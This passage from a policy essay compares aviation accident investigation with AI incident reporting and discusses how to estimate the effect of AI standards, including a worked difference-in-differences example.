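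Aviation also shows that a treaty does not guarantee reports. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, cites IATA's count of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 in its *Infographic* (2026). Only 63% had completed reports, which leaves about 75 without one. In Africa, the completion rate was 19%, according to BusinessDay. More recently, ICAO has reported that the share of accidents with a published final report has risen, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports*.

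Some reports are missing even though nobody chose to withhold them. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) suggests that accidents have become so rare that some states have lost the ability to investigate them properly. Amendments to Annex 13 will clarify that a state may delegate an investigation to another state or a regional body. A similar arrangement could help countries that use foreign AI systems but have few people who can investigate them.

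AI starts with much weaker institutions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack investigators like those in aviation. Two of the main public databases also record different fields. In May 2024 one contained 905 incidents and the other 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Both relied on voluntary reports and offered no incentive to submit them.

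An AI agent's visit to a website is also much easier to overlook than an airliner crash. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, and cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. An AI reporting system therefore needs a way for users and victims to file reports, as well as rules for developers.

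### Evidence that a standard worked

Air travel has become much safer, but this does not show how much the shared reports contributed, because aircraft and training also changed. Searle gives one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025, a fall of about 65% in the accident rate. The trend also depends on the measure used, since ICAO (2026) reports fewer accidents but more deaths in 2025 than in 2024.

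*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report commissioned by NIST, proposes a way to separate a standard's effect from other changes. Researchers would first explain how the experts' time put into the standard is supposed to lead to its final goal, such as more trustworthy AI. They would then estimate what would have happened without the standard, or with a different one. Nobody has yet applied the method to an AI standard.

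Suppose outside laboratories can repeat 20% of the results published by a group of developers, and 50% a year after the group adopts a common record. Over the same year, the figure for developers that did not adopt the record rises from 20% to 35%. In a before-and-after comparison, the record would appear to have raised the adopters' figure by 30 percentage points. Subtracting the other developers' 15-point gain gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 15 points.

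Even that estimate could be too high. Developers that choose to adopt a record may already be improving their testing, so they might have progressed faster than others even without it. Institutes could reduce this problem by introducing the record to willing teams in random order and comparing early users with those still waiting.

Lane treats adoption as the main outcome to measure, using evidence such as downloads, citations and surveys. Adoption data would have quickly shown that System No. 2 was a failure, but that data alone could not show whether System No. 4 made automatic calling available sooner. A historian would need comparable routes without the standard to determine that, and the London to Paris service of 1963 is only one example.

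The number of incident reports is harder to interpret. If reports double after a new law, companies may be causing more harm or reporting more of it. A better measure would be the share of incidents discovered by journalists or victims that were already in the official register. Researchers could also measure how long affected people waited to be told.

The final benefits of an AI standard may take years to appear. Lane cites agricultural research, where investments most often took 11 to 20 years to produce a return. An AI standard could be obsolete by then, so researchers need earlier measures and a baseline from before the standard is introduced. Reuel and colleagues' 2026 count of missing settings provides a baseline for evaluation records. California has no comparable figure for incident reports.
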